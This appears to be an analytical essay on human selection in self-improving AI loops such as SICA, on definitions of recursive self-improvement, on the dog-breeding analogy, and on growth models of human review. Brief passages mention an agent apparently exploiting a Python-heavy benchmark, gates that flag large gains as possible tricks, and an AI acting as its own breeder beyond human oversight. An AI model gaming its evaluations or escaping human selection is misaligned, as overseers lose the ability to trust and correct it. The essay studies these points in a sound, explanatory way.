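# Autonomy from human selection in self-improving AI systems

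## What people choose in a self-improvement loop

Self-improving AI systems change part of themselves, such as their code, prompts or training procedure, and keep working with the change in place. In each cycle of this self-improvement loop, the system proposes changes to itself or its successor, a test or judge evaluates them, and a few are kept for the next cycle. Recursive self-improvement is the stronger case in which the gains also make the system better at producing further gains.

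People have mostly remained involved in these loops. They pick the benchmark, decide which files the system may change, and sometimes approve each change. These are all forms of human selection, which is any choice by people that determines which changes can arise, how they score, or which of them survive. This raises the definitional question of how much human selection a process can contain and still count as *self*-improvement, and the empirical question of whether the human choices shape the results or only support the process that produces them.

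The idea of self-improving machines is much older than the systems. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later tied the phrase recursive self-improvement to a system that expands its own capacity to improve. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, described the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite helps. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the term's history through these three. In all three accounts, people do none of the improving once the first machine is running.

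In practice, researchers took a different approach, partly because nobody produced the proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, hold that nobody can prove in practice that a typical change to an AI system will help, so they score each changed version on test problems, which someone has to choose.

### One loop, step by step

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, a system small enough to explain step by step. SICA is an agent, which here means a language model together with its harness, which is the code, prompts, tools and memory that let the model act.

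The researchers wrote a first agent that could open and overwrite files, run shell commands and call a few sub-agents. A program ran this agent on a set of test problems and stored the agent and its scores in an archive of versions. The program then had the best agent in the archive look through the records, find an improvement to its own code and implement it. One edit could take around an hour. The program ran the edited version on the same tests, added it and its scores to the archive, and had whichever agent now ranked highest make the next edit.

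The 15 rounds cost about $7,000 in model fees. The share of problems solved rose from 17% to a peak of 53% on a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. The rise was uneven. The version from round 12 solved 44% of the problems, but the next version solved 27%.

The agent did the editing, but people chose nearly everything else, starting with the goal. Robeyns and colleagues had the agent improve at programming because an agent is a program, so one that gets better at programming should get better at editing agents. Zhang and colleagues, whose system works on the same principle, call this a key assumption. If it is wrong, the loop may still produce agents that program better, but they will be no better at improving themselves.

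The researchers also chose the benchmark, which had 50 fixed questions from SWE-bench Verified, 50 from LiveCodeBench, whose problems resemble competitive programming, and two exercises in editing files and finding definitions in a codebase. The agent had put together the two exercises at the researchers' prompting. The benchmark seems to have influenced the tools the agent built. In round 9 the agent wrote a tool that locates definitions by parsing Python's syntax, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that it was exploiting the fact that their test problems were mostly in Python. When they used competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions instead, the loop produced little improvement. One of the models inside the agent could already score 87% and 79% on those two sets, respectively, by itself, and in many runs the main agent passed the question to that model.

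The evaluator, meaning whatever scores a candidate change, was a formula:

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

Here *p* is the benchmark score between 0 and 1, *c* the cost in dollars and *t* the time in seconds. An agent that ran into the time limit lost half its utility. People chose those weights; programming doesn't require them. A correct answer that costs 10 dollars and takes just under 300 seconds has a utility of 0.5, and so does a wrong answer that costs nothing and takes no time. Robeyns and colleagues report that much of the early improvement came from faster file editing and lower cost, which is roughly what one would expect when speed and cost carry half the weight.

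People chose the search space, meaning the range of changes the agent could make. It included the agent's whole Python codebase but not the weights of the language models. In ADAS, an earlier and similar system, the editing agent could rewrite only a single function. People also picked the starting models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for most of the work and o3-mini for one sub-agent, and wrote the starting harness, which was already fairly elaborate. The starting point probably matters a good deal, because Robeyns and colleagues found that the agent's first ideas heavily influenced its later ones. A poor early suggestion, such as a fixation on caching open files, often lowered the quality of what followed.

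SICA's archive kept every version, including failures. Its parent selection rule picked the top-scoring version for the loop to modify next. Zhang and colleagues instead used a rule that gave every archived agent some chance of becoming a parent, and they prevented their system from changing that rule.

Many loops also have an acceptance gate, a step at which a person or a rule approves or rejects a proposed change. SICA hardly had one, since a bad version stayed on file and just wasn't used to make the next edit. The gate in *Infinity Machine* (2026), a self-improving research agent, is much more elaborate. It first checks that the edit changes only permitted files, and at most 12 of them. The program then grades the edited version on two sets of tasks and accepts it if neither score drops by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times that of the current version. A person reviews any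 gain larger than 0.3, presumably because a gain that large looks more like a mistake or a trick than an improvement.

People also choose the budget, the stopping point and whether to deploy the agent. The 300-second limit probably held down the first agent's scores, as Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge, and so left more room to improve by being faster. The number of rounds was an input to the algorithm. Somebody decides, outside the algorithm, whether to use the finished agent, publish it or throw it away.

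### When people choose, and what they choose

In SICA, people made almost all of these choices before the run began. They could watch through a web interface, and a language model checked every 30 seconds for agents that were stuck or off task and could cancel them, but the loop did not need a human decision between rounds. The thresholds in *Infinity Machine* are also rules set in advance. However, the review of an unusually large gain is a decision made during the run, as are the operator's ratings of individual runs as good or bad, which affect the system's later choices.

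When people make their choices affects whether they shape a loop or slow it. A rule written before the run applies to every candidate the loop produces and takes no human time per candidate. An approval during the run takes minutes or days each time, and if the reviewer approves nearly everything, delay may be its only effect. Because rules can be written in advance, a loop can run unattended and still have human selection in every round. Loop closure, a common measure of independence, does not account for such rules because it measures how far a loop generates, validates and applies changes without human review.

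People can choose the standard for judging candidates, or they can choose among the candidates. In SICA, people chose the standard by setting the weights in a formula, and the program then used the formula to pick the winners. In *Infinity Machine*, a person who reviews a parked edit is choosing among candidates. Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a case in which people chose only the standard. Agents running on the company's Claude models designed every experiment in a study of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

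A standard that people set only once can still limit which improvements a loop makes. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent whose requests to a literature search tool keep failing. The agent edits its own logging code to record failed requests, learns from the next record that the tool rejects its date format, and fixes the dates. The logging edit does not raise the agent's score by itself, so a loop that keeps a new version only when its total score rises would discard the edit, and the repair that depended on it would not follow. At least one published system cited in the paper uses this rule. People who had set the rule and stopped watching would have no sign that they had lost anything.

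### Rival definitions

Whether a loop with this much human choice in it counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) charts the vocabulary and finds that most of the terms were never reused after someone coined them. Researchers writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, attribute a lot of confusion to differing definitions of "recursive self-improvement". *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) gives perhaps the plainest definition, in which an AI system designs a better one, which then designs an even better one. This definition sets no condition on human involvement.

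Anthropic's essay defines the term much more strictly, as a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The company acknowledges that it does not have such a system yet, partly because people are still better at choosing goals. Even this definition does not clearly rule out human selection. In the most automated future the essay describes, people still work on oversight, validation and verification, and a person who checks a successor and can refuse it is selecting. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by the end of 2028 it is more likely than not that someone could tell a system "Make a better version of yourself" and it would do so completely autonomously. A person would still give that instruction, though the system would apparently have to work out what *better* means. The same article also applies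 the term to AI that merely speeds up AI research, which Anthropic reports seeing already.

Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, would reject both usages. As he reads Yudkowsky's 2008 usage, the term applies to an AI that rewrites the algorithm it is running on, not to a laboratory of automated researchers who train the next model. His objection is about what gets rewritten and has little to do with human choice.

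Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, instead draws the boundary of the "self" around a whole research system, including its models, computers, evaluation procedures and staff. Human researchers "may remain inside this system boundary". He asks whether gains multiply from one development cycle to the next. People affect this through what he calls operational closure, the fraction of a potential research gain that survives the development process and reaches the successor system. (This differs from loop closure.) A laboratory whose staff check and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently can have high operational closure, while an unattended workflow whose outputs keep failing evaluation has little. On this view, a system can count as self-improving even if people do the selecting. But the "self" is then something like a company, and finding that the company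 improves itself doesn't establish what the AI in it could have done alone.

In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) focus on the part of the loop that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes, which they call the improver. They ask whether the loop revises the improver itself, keeps the revision and uses it to produce later generations. Producing a series of better agents does not meet this test. In one of their examples, AIDE² accumulated rewrites of a research agent, but the outer program that did the rewriting stayed the same. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses nearly the same test and classifies systems as precursors if their outer rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating changes stay largely fixed.

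SICA partly meets the definition of Liu and colleagues. The agent that edits is also the agent being edited, so the part of the improver that proposes changes is itself changed whenever a new agent scores highest, but the scoring formula and the selection rule stay fixed. Robeyns and colleagues call SICA fully self-improving because the editor and the edited are one agent. The definition of Liu and colleagues covers people only indirectly. A scoring rule that someone wrote and locked is a part of the improver that the loop cannot revise, and arguably so is a human reviewer. Liu and colleagues do not require every part to be open to revision, so it is unclear how much of the improver can be locked before a system no longer meets their definition.

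*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026), which describes a "human-seeded, AI-expanded" pattern, sets a more lenient standard for systems of this kind. It requires that an AI-driven process propose the changes, that feedback on some external task influence which versions survive, and that survivors can start later rounds. It doesn't matter who wrote the task or the survival rule. SICA would easily meet this standard.

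*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) accepts that a mixed arrangement of people, agents and automatic evaluators can improve recursively, provided that the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for more. It reserves the term *autonomous* recursive self-improvement for cases with limited human direction, and states that "the degree and location of human involvement must be specified" without setting a threshold. This is closer to a disclosure requirement than a definition, but it may be the most useful of the proposals for weighing evidence, because two researchers who disagree about whether SICA counts as autonomous recursive self-improvement can still agree that people wrote its scoring formula and that the agent wrote its own editing tools.

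### What the evidence has to answer

Whether a given human choice matters is an empirical question with three parts. The first is whether the gains would have come without it. To test this, one would rerun the loop with the choice removed or replaced by something arbitrary, such as a random parent instead of the top scorer, and measure how much of the rise from 17% to 53% remains. The second is whether the gains would have differed in kind. A loop scored only on accuracy might have improved just as much without ever producing an efficient way to edit files. The third is whether the system could have made the choice itself. SICA's agent did assemble two of its own test sets, but people prompted it to do so and set the weights.

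A rule might be necessary for the gains even if the model would have written it unaided. In that case, a person wrote the rule only because the experiment happened to be designed that way.

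## The comparison with breeding and natural selection

One way to deny that SICA improved itself is to compare it with a breed of dog. The puppies in a litter differ from one another, and the differences arise in the dogs, but a breeder decides which puppies will go on to have puppies of their own. After enough generations the dogs may be faster or gentler, and nobody would say that they had improved themselves. SICA's agent wrote the edits, but a formula that people had written picked the winner. In steps, the argument is this:

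1. In dog breeding, the variation arises in the dogs, but the breeder decides which variations count as better.
2. Whoever decides what counts as better does the improving.
3. In a loop that uses a human benchmark, people decide what counts as better.
4. So people improve the AI system, and it does not improve itself.

Steps 1 and 3 are true of SICA and systems like it, so the argument depends on step 2.

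In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich come close to making this argument. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich apply the same test to AI and conclude that current systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. A system may contain routines that make it better at its tasks, but GPT-4, their example, did not bring about GPT-5. But they are answering Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who had argued that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. They reply that a breeder can select for docility instead, which requires only that someone with foresight does the selecting. This reply does not depend on who did the improving, so the paper does not establish step 2.

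### What breeders do

Charles Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* (1859) with domestic animals and gave breeders a lot of credit, writing that "nature gives successive variations; man adds them up". In what he called methodical selection, a breeder chooses parents to suit a definite aim. Sheep breeders in Saxony laid each merino on a table to mark and grade it three times, some months apart, before choosing the best for breeding. The pigeon breeder Sir John Sebright used to say that he could produce any given feather in three years but needed six for the head and beak.

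Darwin's best evidence that selection matters comes from cases where it was missing. He wrote that strawberries had no doubt always varied, but nobody paid attention to the slight varieties. Once gardeners picked out the plants with larger, earlier or better fruit and raised seedlings from them, many fine new varieties appeared within a few decades. Gardeners also crossed the plants with other species, so selection alone may not explain the new varieties. Cats roam at night, so nobody can control their mating, and distinct breeds of cat were rare. A breeder who can't choose the parents has little control over the offspring, which suggests that the rule for selecting parents in a self-improvement loop deserves as much attention as the score.

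Much human selection changed breeds without anyone intending it. Darwin called this unconscious selection and thought it more important than deliberate selection. In his example, a man who keeps pointers tries to own good dogs and breeds from his best ones, with "no wish or expectation of permanently altering the breed", but over centuries this practice alters the breed anyway. Two English owners, Buckley and Burgess, kept flocks of Leicester sheep from the same stock for more than fifty years without crossing them with other sheep. The flocks ended up looking like two different varieties, which neither man had planned.

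Unconscious selection weakens one possible argument for a self-improvement loop's autonomy, that people can't have shaped a result they never intended. SICA's developers did not ask for a tool that parses Python, but they chose problems that were mostly in Python. A laboratory that builds each new agent on whichever earlier one worked best is also selecting, even if nobody there has written down a standard.

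Darwin's account also limits what breeders can take credit for. The first person to prefer a pigeon with a slightly larger tail "never dreamed" what its descendants would become, and Darwin thought it wrong, in most cases, to say that anyone tried to make a fantail. Breeders could choose only among the tails their birds already had. They could also hardly select what they could not see, and Darwin used this to explain why domestic breeds differ so much on the outside and so little in their internal organs. Selection by benchmark has a similar limit. The organisation of SICA's code, for instance, affected its score only through accuracy, cost and time.

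### Fitness functions as artificial selection

Computer scientists have used genetic algorithms to breed programs and designs for decades. The programmer represents each candidate solution as a string of data. A fitness function gives every candidate a score, and the program copies the high scorers into the next round with random changes and recombinations. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) describes how Karl Sims evolved the bodies and movements of virtual creatures in a simulated physical world, using fitness functions that rewarded behaviour such as moving forward or following a target.

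Researchers usually liken selection by a fitness function to artificial selection. The function reflects a preference someone had before the run, like a breeder's idea of a good pigeon, and the candidates take no part in their own reproduction. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, wrote that in most evolutionary simulations the program selects by criteria built into it, and the candidates "do not contain the mechanism for replication". He concluded that such artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection".

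The difference between breeding and natural selection is a matter of degree, as Ray's (1996) table of synthetic evolution systems shows. In one system, Genetic Images, the user keeps whatever looks good, much as a pigeon breeder does. In another, pairs of Sims's creatures compete for possession of a block. The scoring rule is fixed, but a creature's score depends on opponents that are also evolving, and Ray classed the selection as partly natural. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* invokes Darwinian evolution for its branching archive of coding agents, but the agents are closer to the creatures Sims evolved for walking than to the ones that competed, because each agent earns its score on a benchmark that people made, whatever the other agents do.

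### Worlds without a score

In the late 1980s the physicist Norman Packard built a model of evolution with no explicit fitness function. He called the process in it intrinsic adaptation, as opposed to extrinsic adaptation to a standard that the programmer supplies. *Creativity in Evolution* groups his model with Ray's because selection in both comes from competition for limited resources. *Adaptation of Mutation Rates in a Simple Model of Evolution* (Bedau and Seymour, 1995) uses a model of this type. Its agents live on a flat grid where a resource runs down and is periodically replenished. The program doesn't rank the agents, and whether they survive and reproduce depends on how well they find the resource and on their own metabolism.

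Ray's own system, Tierra, began with a single program of 80 instructions that did nothing except copy itself. He placed it in a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The copies made further copies until the memory was full, and the operating system then removed older programs to make room. Random errors occasionally changed a copy. Programs that copied themselves faster left more descendants, so the population became faster, although Ray had not scored programs on speed. Then parasites appeared, which were short programs that could reproduce only with the help of longer ones. Programs that resisted the parasites and "hyperparasites" that exploited the parasites to reproduce followed.

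Ray's design made parasites possible, though nobody had asked for them. In most machine languages, an instruction to jump to another piece of code gives a numerical address. In Tierra it gives a short pattern, and the machine searches outward in both directions for the complementary pattern, which may lie inside another program. A program can write only in its own block of memory, but it can read and run its neighbour's code. A program that has lost its copying routine can therefore use another program's. Ray took the idea of matching patterns from the way protein molecules find each other. He also kept the language to 32 instructions, because a random change to ordinary machine code nearly always breaks it. He acknowledged that the operating system and the instruction set determine which interactions between programs are possible. Taylor points out that these same features ruled out many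 other conceivable interactions.

A world without a score therefore still contains human selection, because its builders choose the physics instead of the goal. Researchers disagree about how much the builders must choose. Thomas Miconi, who has built such worlds, argues that the programmer must always design some part of reproduction in advance. Taylor thinks this depends on how the world represents the boundary between an organism and its environment.

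The record does not support Ray's view that artificial selection must be less creative. By Taylor's account, every run of Tierra eventually reached a point where new variations made no difference to survival. Avida, a later system inspired by Tierra, produced complex features, but its designers had supplied nine rewards for progressively harder computations. Taylor counted the contests between Sims's creatures among the most impressive results in virtual evolution up to 2014, and those creatures had a fixed external score and a rich physical world to compete in. Small populations and short runs may partly explain why worlds without a score have been disappointing, but removing the score has not been enough to keep evolution going.

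The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley took a middle course with novelty search, which drops the objective and favours candidates whose behaviour differs from what the search has already produced. People still shape the evaluation, because someone has to define what counts as different. If a programmer measures the novelty of maze-exploring robots by where they stop, two robots that reach the same corner by different routes count as the same, and the search does not favour keeping both. Taylor's later paper, *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018), therefore classes novelty search as a method with an extrinsic evaluation at its core.

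### Who does the improving

That paper also gives a way to check the comparison with breeding part by part. It describes any evolutionary system with three functions, which look like this if one leaves out the surroundings and the fixed laws of the world:

$$p = M(g), \qquad (l, s, m) = E(p), \qquad g' = R(p, m)$$

Here *g* is what an individual inherits, such as a genome or source code, and *M* turns it into a working body or program, *p*. The evaluation *E* determines how long the individual lives (*l*), when it reproduces (*s*) and with which mates (*m*). *R* then produces the offspring's inheritance, *g′*. Each function is intrinsic if the system's own parts carry it out, in which case it can change as they change, and extrinsic if a fixed mechanism outside the system carries it out.

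In dog breeding, *M* and *R* are intrinsic, since dogs grow and reproduce by their own biology, and the breeder takes over most of *E*. In SICA, *E* is a fixed program. *M* is also largely fixed, because the same programming language and language models turn each version's code into a working agent. *R* is the agent itself, which writes the next version's code. SICA therefore looks a lot like dog breeding, with variation coming from inside the system and evaluation from outside.

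SICA differs from breeding in how the variation arises. Puppies differ from their parents in ways unrelated to what the breeder wants, whereas SICA's agent chooses its edits because it predicts they will help. Boudry and Friederich recognise that intelligence can direct variation as well as selection, but they consider selection more consequential, because the selector determines what the process selects for even when the variation is random. That is reasonable if the question is whether AI systems will turn out selfish, but it doesn't show that the selector made the improvements. If a client tells a programmer that a website must load in under a second, the client has decided what counts as better, but the programmer who finds and fixes the slow code has improved the website. Step 2 of the breeder argument is false in this case, and it would be just as false if the programmer were a program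 working on its own code.

Some agents also change the process that generates their variation, which bred animals do not. SICA edited its own editing tools, and other systems can rewrite more of their own search procedure. The sources of variation evolve in nature too. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* mentions genes that raise the mutation rate and mechanisms that correct copying errors, and in the model that Bedau and Seymour studied, the mutation rates themselves adapted. However, no organism in these cases redesigns anything. Lineages with a more useful mutation rate leave more descendants, so the rate spreads. In contrast, an agent that rewrites its file editor because its edits keep failing has found a fault in its own method and tried to repair it.

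Another problem with step 2 is that wild animals did not choose their standard either. A hare can't decide whether speed matters to its survival. If an outside standard were enough to rule out self-improvement, it would do so under natural selection as well as under a breeder. A defender of the breeder argument could accept this and reply that hares don't improve themselves, since natural selection improves them. That seems right, but it gives up the point of the comparison, which was that the breeder makes the difference. Neither dogs nor hares count as self-improving, because neither works out a change to itself and makes it.

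Darwin did distinguish the two kinds of selection by whom they benefit. He wrote that breeders select for their own benefit, while nature selects only for the benefit of the creature itself. One could base the breeder argument on this difference and call a loop breeding whenever its standard serves people. SICA would then be a mixed case. Half of its formula rewarded speed and low cost, which mainly benefit whoever pays for the model. The other half rewarded programming, which is also the skill the agent uses to edit itself, if the researchers' key assumption holds.

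The choice of standard still affects how far a loop can go. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* considers organisms that can alter both *M* and *R*, and can therefore escape many dead ends. If *E* never changes, their evolution still stops once they have all reached the best result that *E* allows. SICA's utility can't exceed 1, which an agent would reach by answering everything correctly, instantly and for free. After that, no edit could raise its score, however good it had become at editing. This limit exists because the standard is fixed, not because people wrote it. Sims wrote the rule about the block, but his creatures still faced a harder test whenever their opponents improved.

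Whether selection is intrinsic or extrinsic also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The same paper points out that an evolving world may come to include an intelligent species that practises farming or eugenics. Selection by that species would be intrinsic to the world but extrinsic to the sheep it farms. For AI, Burtsev's definition similarly counts the research staff as part of the system that improves. This puts the breeder inside the system, so the breeder argument counts only against the narrower claim that the agent improved itself.

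The comparison is still useful for identifying who sets the standard. In SICA the researchers set it, so it would be wrong to say that the agent chose its own direction. The comparison does not settle who does the improving, because that depends on who finds and makes the changes. In SICA the agent did most of that work.

An animal that escapes its breeder goes feral, and blind natural selection takes over. If people also stopped setting the standard for AI systems, the same would not have to happen. Boudry and Friederich think that a system capable of recursive self-improvement might instead plan its own evolution by explicit criteria, and so act as its own breeder. It is unclear whether it could keep improving without some outside signal of what is correct. Its first criteria would most likely come from the training its developers gave it, so even this line of descent would begin with human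 selection.

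## Growth models of human involvement as a limit on pace

One can accept that people set the standard in most self-improvement loops and still think their involvement affects only speed. AI does a growing share of the work of building AI, but that work has to wait for the remaining people, whose attention is limited. If they add only delay, removing them would speed up the process without changing what kind of process it is, and a loop that includes people would already count as slow self-improvement.

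AI's share of the work is growing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic figures for how much of the company's research and development AI carried out while people supervised it only in broad terms. The share was 1% in March 2026 and had reached 26% by August. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), weak improvement loops that still include people are arguably already running, and full autonomy could produce the most dramatic growth.

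Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* makes the boldest version of the argument, in reply to the objection that people still choose which problems to work on and that this choice matters most. It answers that paradigm-shifting ideas, such as the Transformer design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, according to the essay, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that. Anthropic holds that "a conservative reading of our evidence still implies compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires good research taste, meaning the judgement to pick worthwhile problems, tell sound results from doubtful ones and drop approaches that are going nowhere. In that case, people would spend most of their time on the few percent of the work that sets direction, and each of them would steer far more work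 than before.

Steering more work speeds up progress, but it doesn't by itself make gains compound. If a researcher steers ten times as much work as before, both this year and next, progress is faster but isn't accelerating. For gains to compound, each round of improvement has to make the next more productive by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems. Several growth models from 2025 and 2026 give conditions for this, and they differ in where they include people.

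### A threshold for compounding

Burtsev offers the most useful model for this question because he separates the time that a development process takes from the work that it loses. He measures research capability by how far the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale. Four quantities then describe the loop:

- Recursive gain, *a*, is the proportional rise in research productivity that a small increase in capability would bring if nothing downstream got in the way.
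- Operational closure, *χ*, is, as before, the share of that gain that reaches the successor system.
- Frontier hardness, *σ*, is the rate at which further progress gets harder as capability rises.
- Delay, *τ*, is the time between an improvement and its return as higher research productivity.

Now suppose that a laboratory gets slightly ahead of the path it would otherwise have followed. Call this small lead *ξ*, and let *v* be the speed at which capability is currently rising. The lead changes according to

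$$\dot{\xi}(t) = -v\sigma\,\xi(t) + v\chi a\,\xi(t-\tau)$$

The first term shrinks the lead, because a more advanced laboratory faces harder problems. The second term adds to it, because the lead a time *τ* ago makes the laboratory's research more productive now.

The threshold is the case in which the lead stays constant. A constant lead has the same size now as it had a time *τ* ago, so the delay makes no difference. The speed *v* multiplies both terms, so it cancels. What remains is *χa* = *σ*, and the test is therefore

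$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if *R* is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. *R* works like the reproduction number of an infection, which spreads if each case causes more than one further case on average.

More researchers, money or computers raise *v* and speed up progress, but in this model they do not change the threshold. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that gains are compounding. A laboratory with a large budget can advance quickly with *R* below 1, and one that has just crossed the threshold may still advance at an ordinary pace.

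The delay matters once *R* is above 1, because it limits how fast a gain can grow. As research gets very fast, the growth rate of the lead approaches

$$\frac{\ln R}{\tau}$$

At that point the research itself takes almost no time, so each cycle lasts about *τ* and multiplies the lead by *R*. Extra effort can't raise the growth rate past this limit, which increases only with a shorter cycle or a higher *R*.

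### Delay and loss

In one of Burtsev's scenarios, *a* is 3, *σ* starts at 2 and *χ* starts at 0.5, so *R* starts at 0.75 and gains fade. If the laboratory could raise closure (*χ*) to 0.8 with everything else unchanged, *R* would be 1.2 and gains would compound. With these values of *a* and *σ*, *R* reaches 1 at a closure of two thirds. The table applies the high-speed limit to both cases, with a delay of six months and then of three.

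| Closure *χ* | Delay *τ* | *R* | What happens to a small gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 0.75 | halves in about 14 months |
| 0.5 | 3 months | 0.75 | halves in about 7 months |
| 0.8 | 6 months | 1.2 | doubles in about 23 months |
| 0.8 | 3 months | 1.2 | doubles in about 11 months |

Halving the delay doubles the speed at which gains compound or fade, but no cut in the delay changes which of the two happens. The pace argument is therefore right about a reviewer who approves everything after a wait, but wrong about one who rejects a lot of useful work, because those rejections lower *χ* and can keep *R* below 1.

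Reviewers can also raise closure. Suppose a laboratory dismisses its reviewers, which cuts the delay from six months to three but lets through enough faulty work to spoil some of the good work. Closure drops from 0.8 to 0.6, and *R* falls from 1.2 to 0.9. The laboratory's cycle is faster, but its gains have stopped compounding, which couldn't happen if people contributed only delay.

Limited attention can also cause work to be lost. Burtsev notes that human review may become a constraint as throughput rises, so that *χ* depends on the scale of operation. Suppose that agents produce 100 useful contributions a week and reviewers can review 80 of them. Closure is 0.8. If better agents produce 200 and the reviewers can still review only 80, closure is 0.4 and *R* falls to 0.6. Even 0.6 is probably too high, since the threshold depends on what an *additional* gain returns, and when the reviewers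 are fully occupied an additional contribution merely displaces another. The reviewers could do better by picking the best 80, but then they would be selecting, and the quality of their choices would matter as well as the time they took.

The laboratory could instead queue the surplus. With 200 contributions arriving each week and 80 leaving, the wait would grow by a week and a half every week, and before long much of the work would be out of date by the time anyone read it. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as its staff began to push more code, which is an early sign of this kind of pressure.

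The figures in the table depend on research being very fast. Burtsev assumes that his scenarios start at a pace that would take 24 years to reach artificial general intelligence without any feedback. At that pace, a gain at an *R* of 1.2 would take about 44 years to double if conditions stayed the same, and halving the delay would save about one year. A few months of review therefore hardly affect even the pace when the research itself is slow.

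Burtsev chose these values to illustrate different kinds of growth, and nobody has measured *a*, *χ* or *σ* directly. The threshold also looks less dramatic in his scenarios than the word suggests. With *a* = 3, closure rises as the AI improves, but so does hardness. *R* climbs to only about 1.06 and drops below 1 again before the system reaches artificial general intelligence, which takes about 13 years. With *a* = 0.5, the system never crosses the threshold and takes about 21 years, which is still sooner than with no feedback. A defender of the pace argument could fairly say that a period of compounding gains ultimately just makes the system reach each level sooner, but it can be much sooner. The system reaches the higher level that Burtsev labels superintelligence after about 25 years with *a* = 3 and 74 with *a* = 0.5.

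People also decide what a laboratory shares. Burtsev extends the model to several organisations that learn from one another, and shows that gains can compound across the group even if they would fade inside every member. If two laboratories each have an *R* of 0.8 alone, and each picks up another 0.3 from the other's advances, together they have an *R* of 1.1. If both stop publishing, *R* returns to 0.8. A decision about secrecy, which no reviewer inside either loop makes, would therefore determine whether gains compound.

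In some growth models, capability goes to infinity at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this is impossible unless the time for one trip around the loop, which he calls the generation time, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every trip takes at least a week, only a limited number fit before any given date, and if each adds a finite amount, capability on that date is finite. A compulsory week of human approval in every cycle would therefore rule out this kind of growth, although growth could still be faster than exponential. Any other step with a minimum length would have the same effect. Training runs can take three months or more, as Chan and colleagues point out, so human approval may not be the step that matters. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. In practice, a minimum delay would affect how long growth could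 keep speeding up before something else stopped it.

### The slowest human step

Another group of models leaves delay out and looks at the share of the work that only people can do. The simplest is Amdahl's law, from computer science. If *N* agents can divide a share *p* of a job among themselves and the rest has to go through one worker, the job gets faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

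If people keep 5% of the work, the speedup *S* stays below 20 however many agents there are. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people who work with AI agents, treating whatever is new in a task as the part that can't be divided, because a person has to think it through in sequence. More agents don't shorten that part, but they let the person take on more routine problems in the same time.

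A laboratory could move its researchers and money to the tasks AI can't do, so people's share of the work need not stay as slow as Amdahl's law assumes. Jones (2025) allows for this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. He treats research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another, and asks how much faster it would go if AI became infinitely good at some of the tasks people do now. In his example, research would go at most 4 times as fast if AI took over a quarter of those tasks, and at most 225 times as fast if it took over 90%.

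The second figure is much higher than Amdahl's law would suggest because people concentrate on the tasks that are left. With a tenth of the tasks remaining, people have a tenth as much to do and each task gets ten times the labour, which together give a factor of 100. The other factor of 2.25 comes from the machines, which took up a third of the budget at the start and now cost nothing and cause no delay.

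These figures assume fairly strong bottlenecks, at a level that fits the median research field according to an earlier estimate Jones cites. He also argues for bottlenecks from everyday experience. His computer does in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

Both models cap the speed of research, which is a problem for Anthropic's claim. Once research reaches the cap, better AI no longer helps, and progress slows again because ideas keep getting harder to find. The cap could be high enough to allow a long acceleration first. If only 5% of research tasks needed people, the maximum speedup would be 20-fold under Amdahl's law, or around 400-fold if the researchers were concentrated on those tasks. But if the human share never falls below some level, the acceleration eventually ends.

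What if the share keeps shrinking? Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds a model in which AI never takes over research completely and progress can still accelerate indefinitely. With *L* human researchers and a share *h* of tasks that only people can do, the most research that unlimited AI labour could support is

$$\text{ceiling} = L\,h^{-1/(1-\epsilon)}$$

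Here *ε*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how easily one task can substitute for another. A value of 0.5 corresponds to the bottlenecks in Jones's example, where halving the human share quadruples the ceiling. Tadepalli uses 0.61, so the same halving raises the ceiling about sixfold. Each advance in AI lowers *h*, which raises the ceiling. The human tasks don't stop the acceleration as long as the ceiling rises faster than research gets harder.

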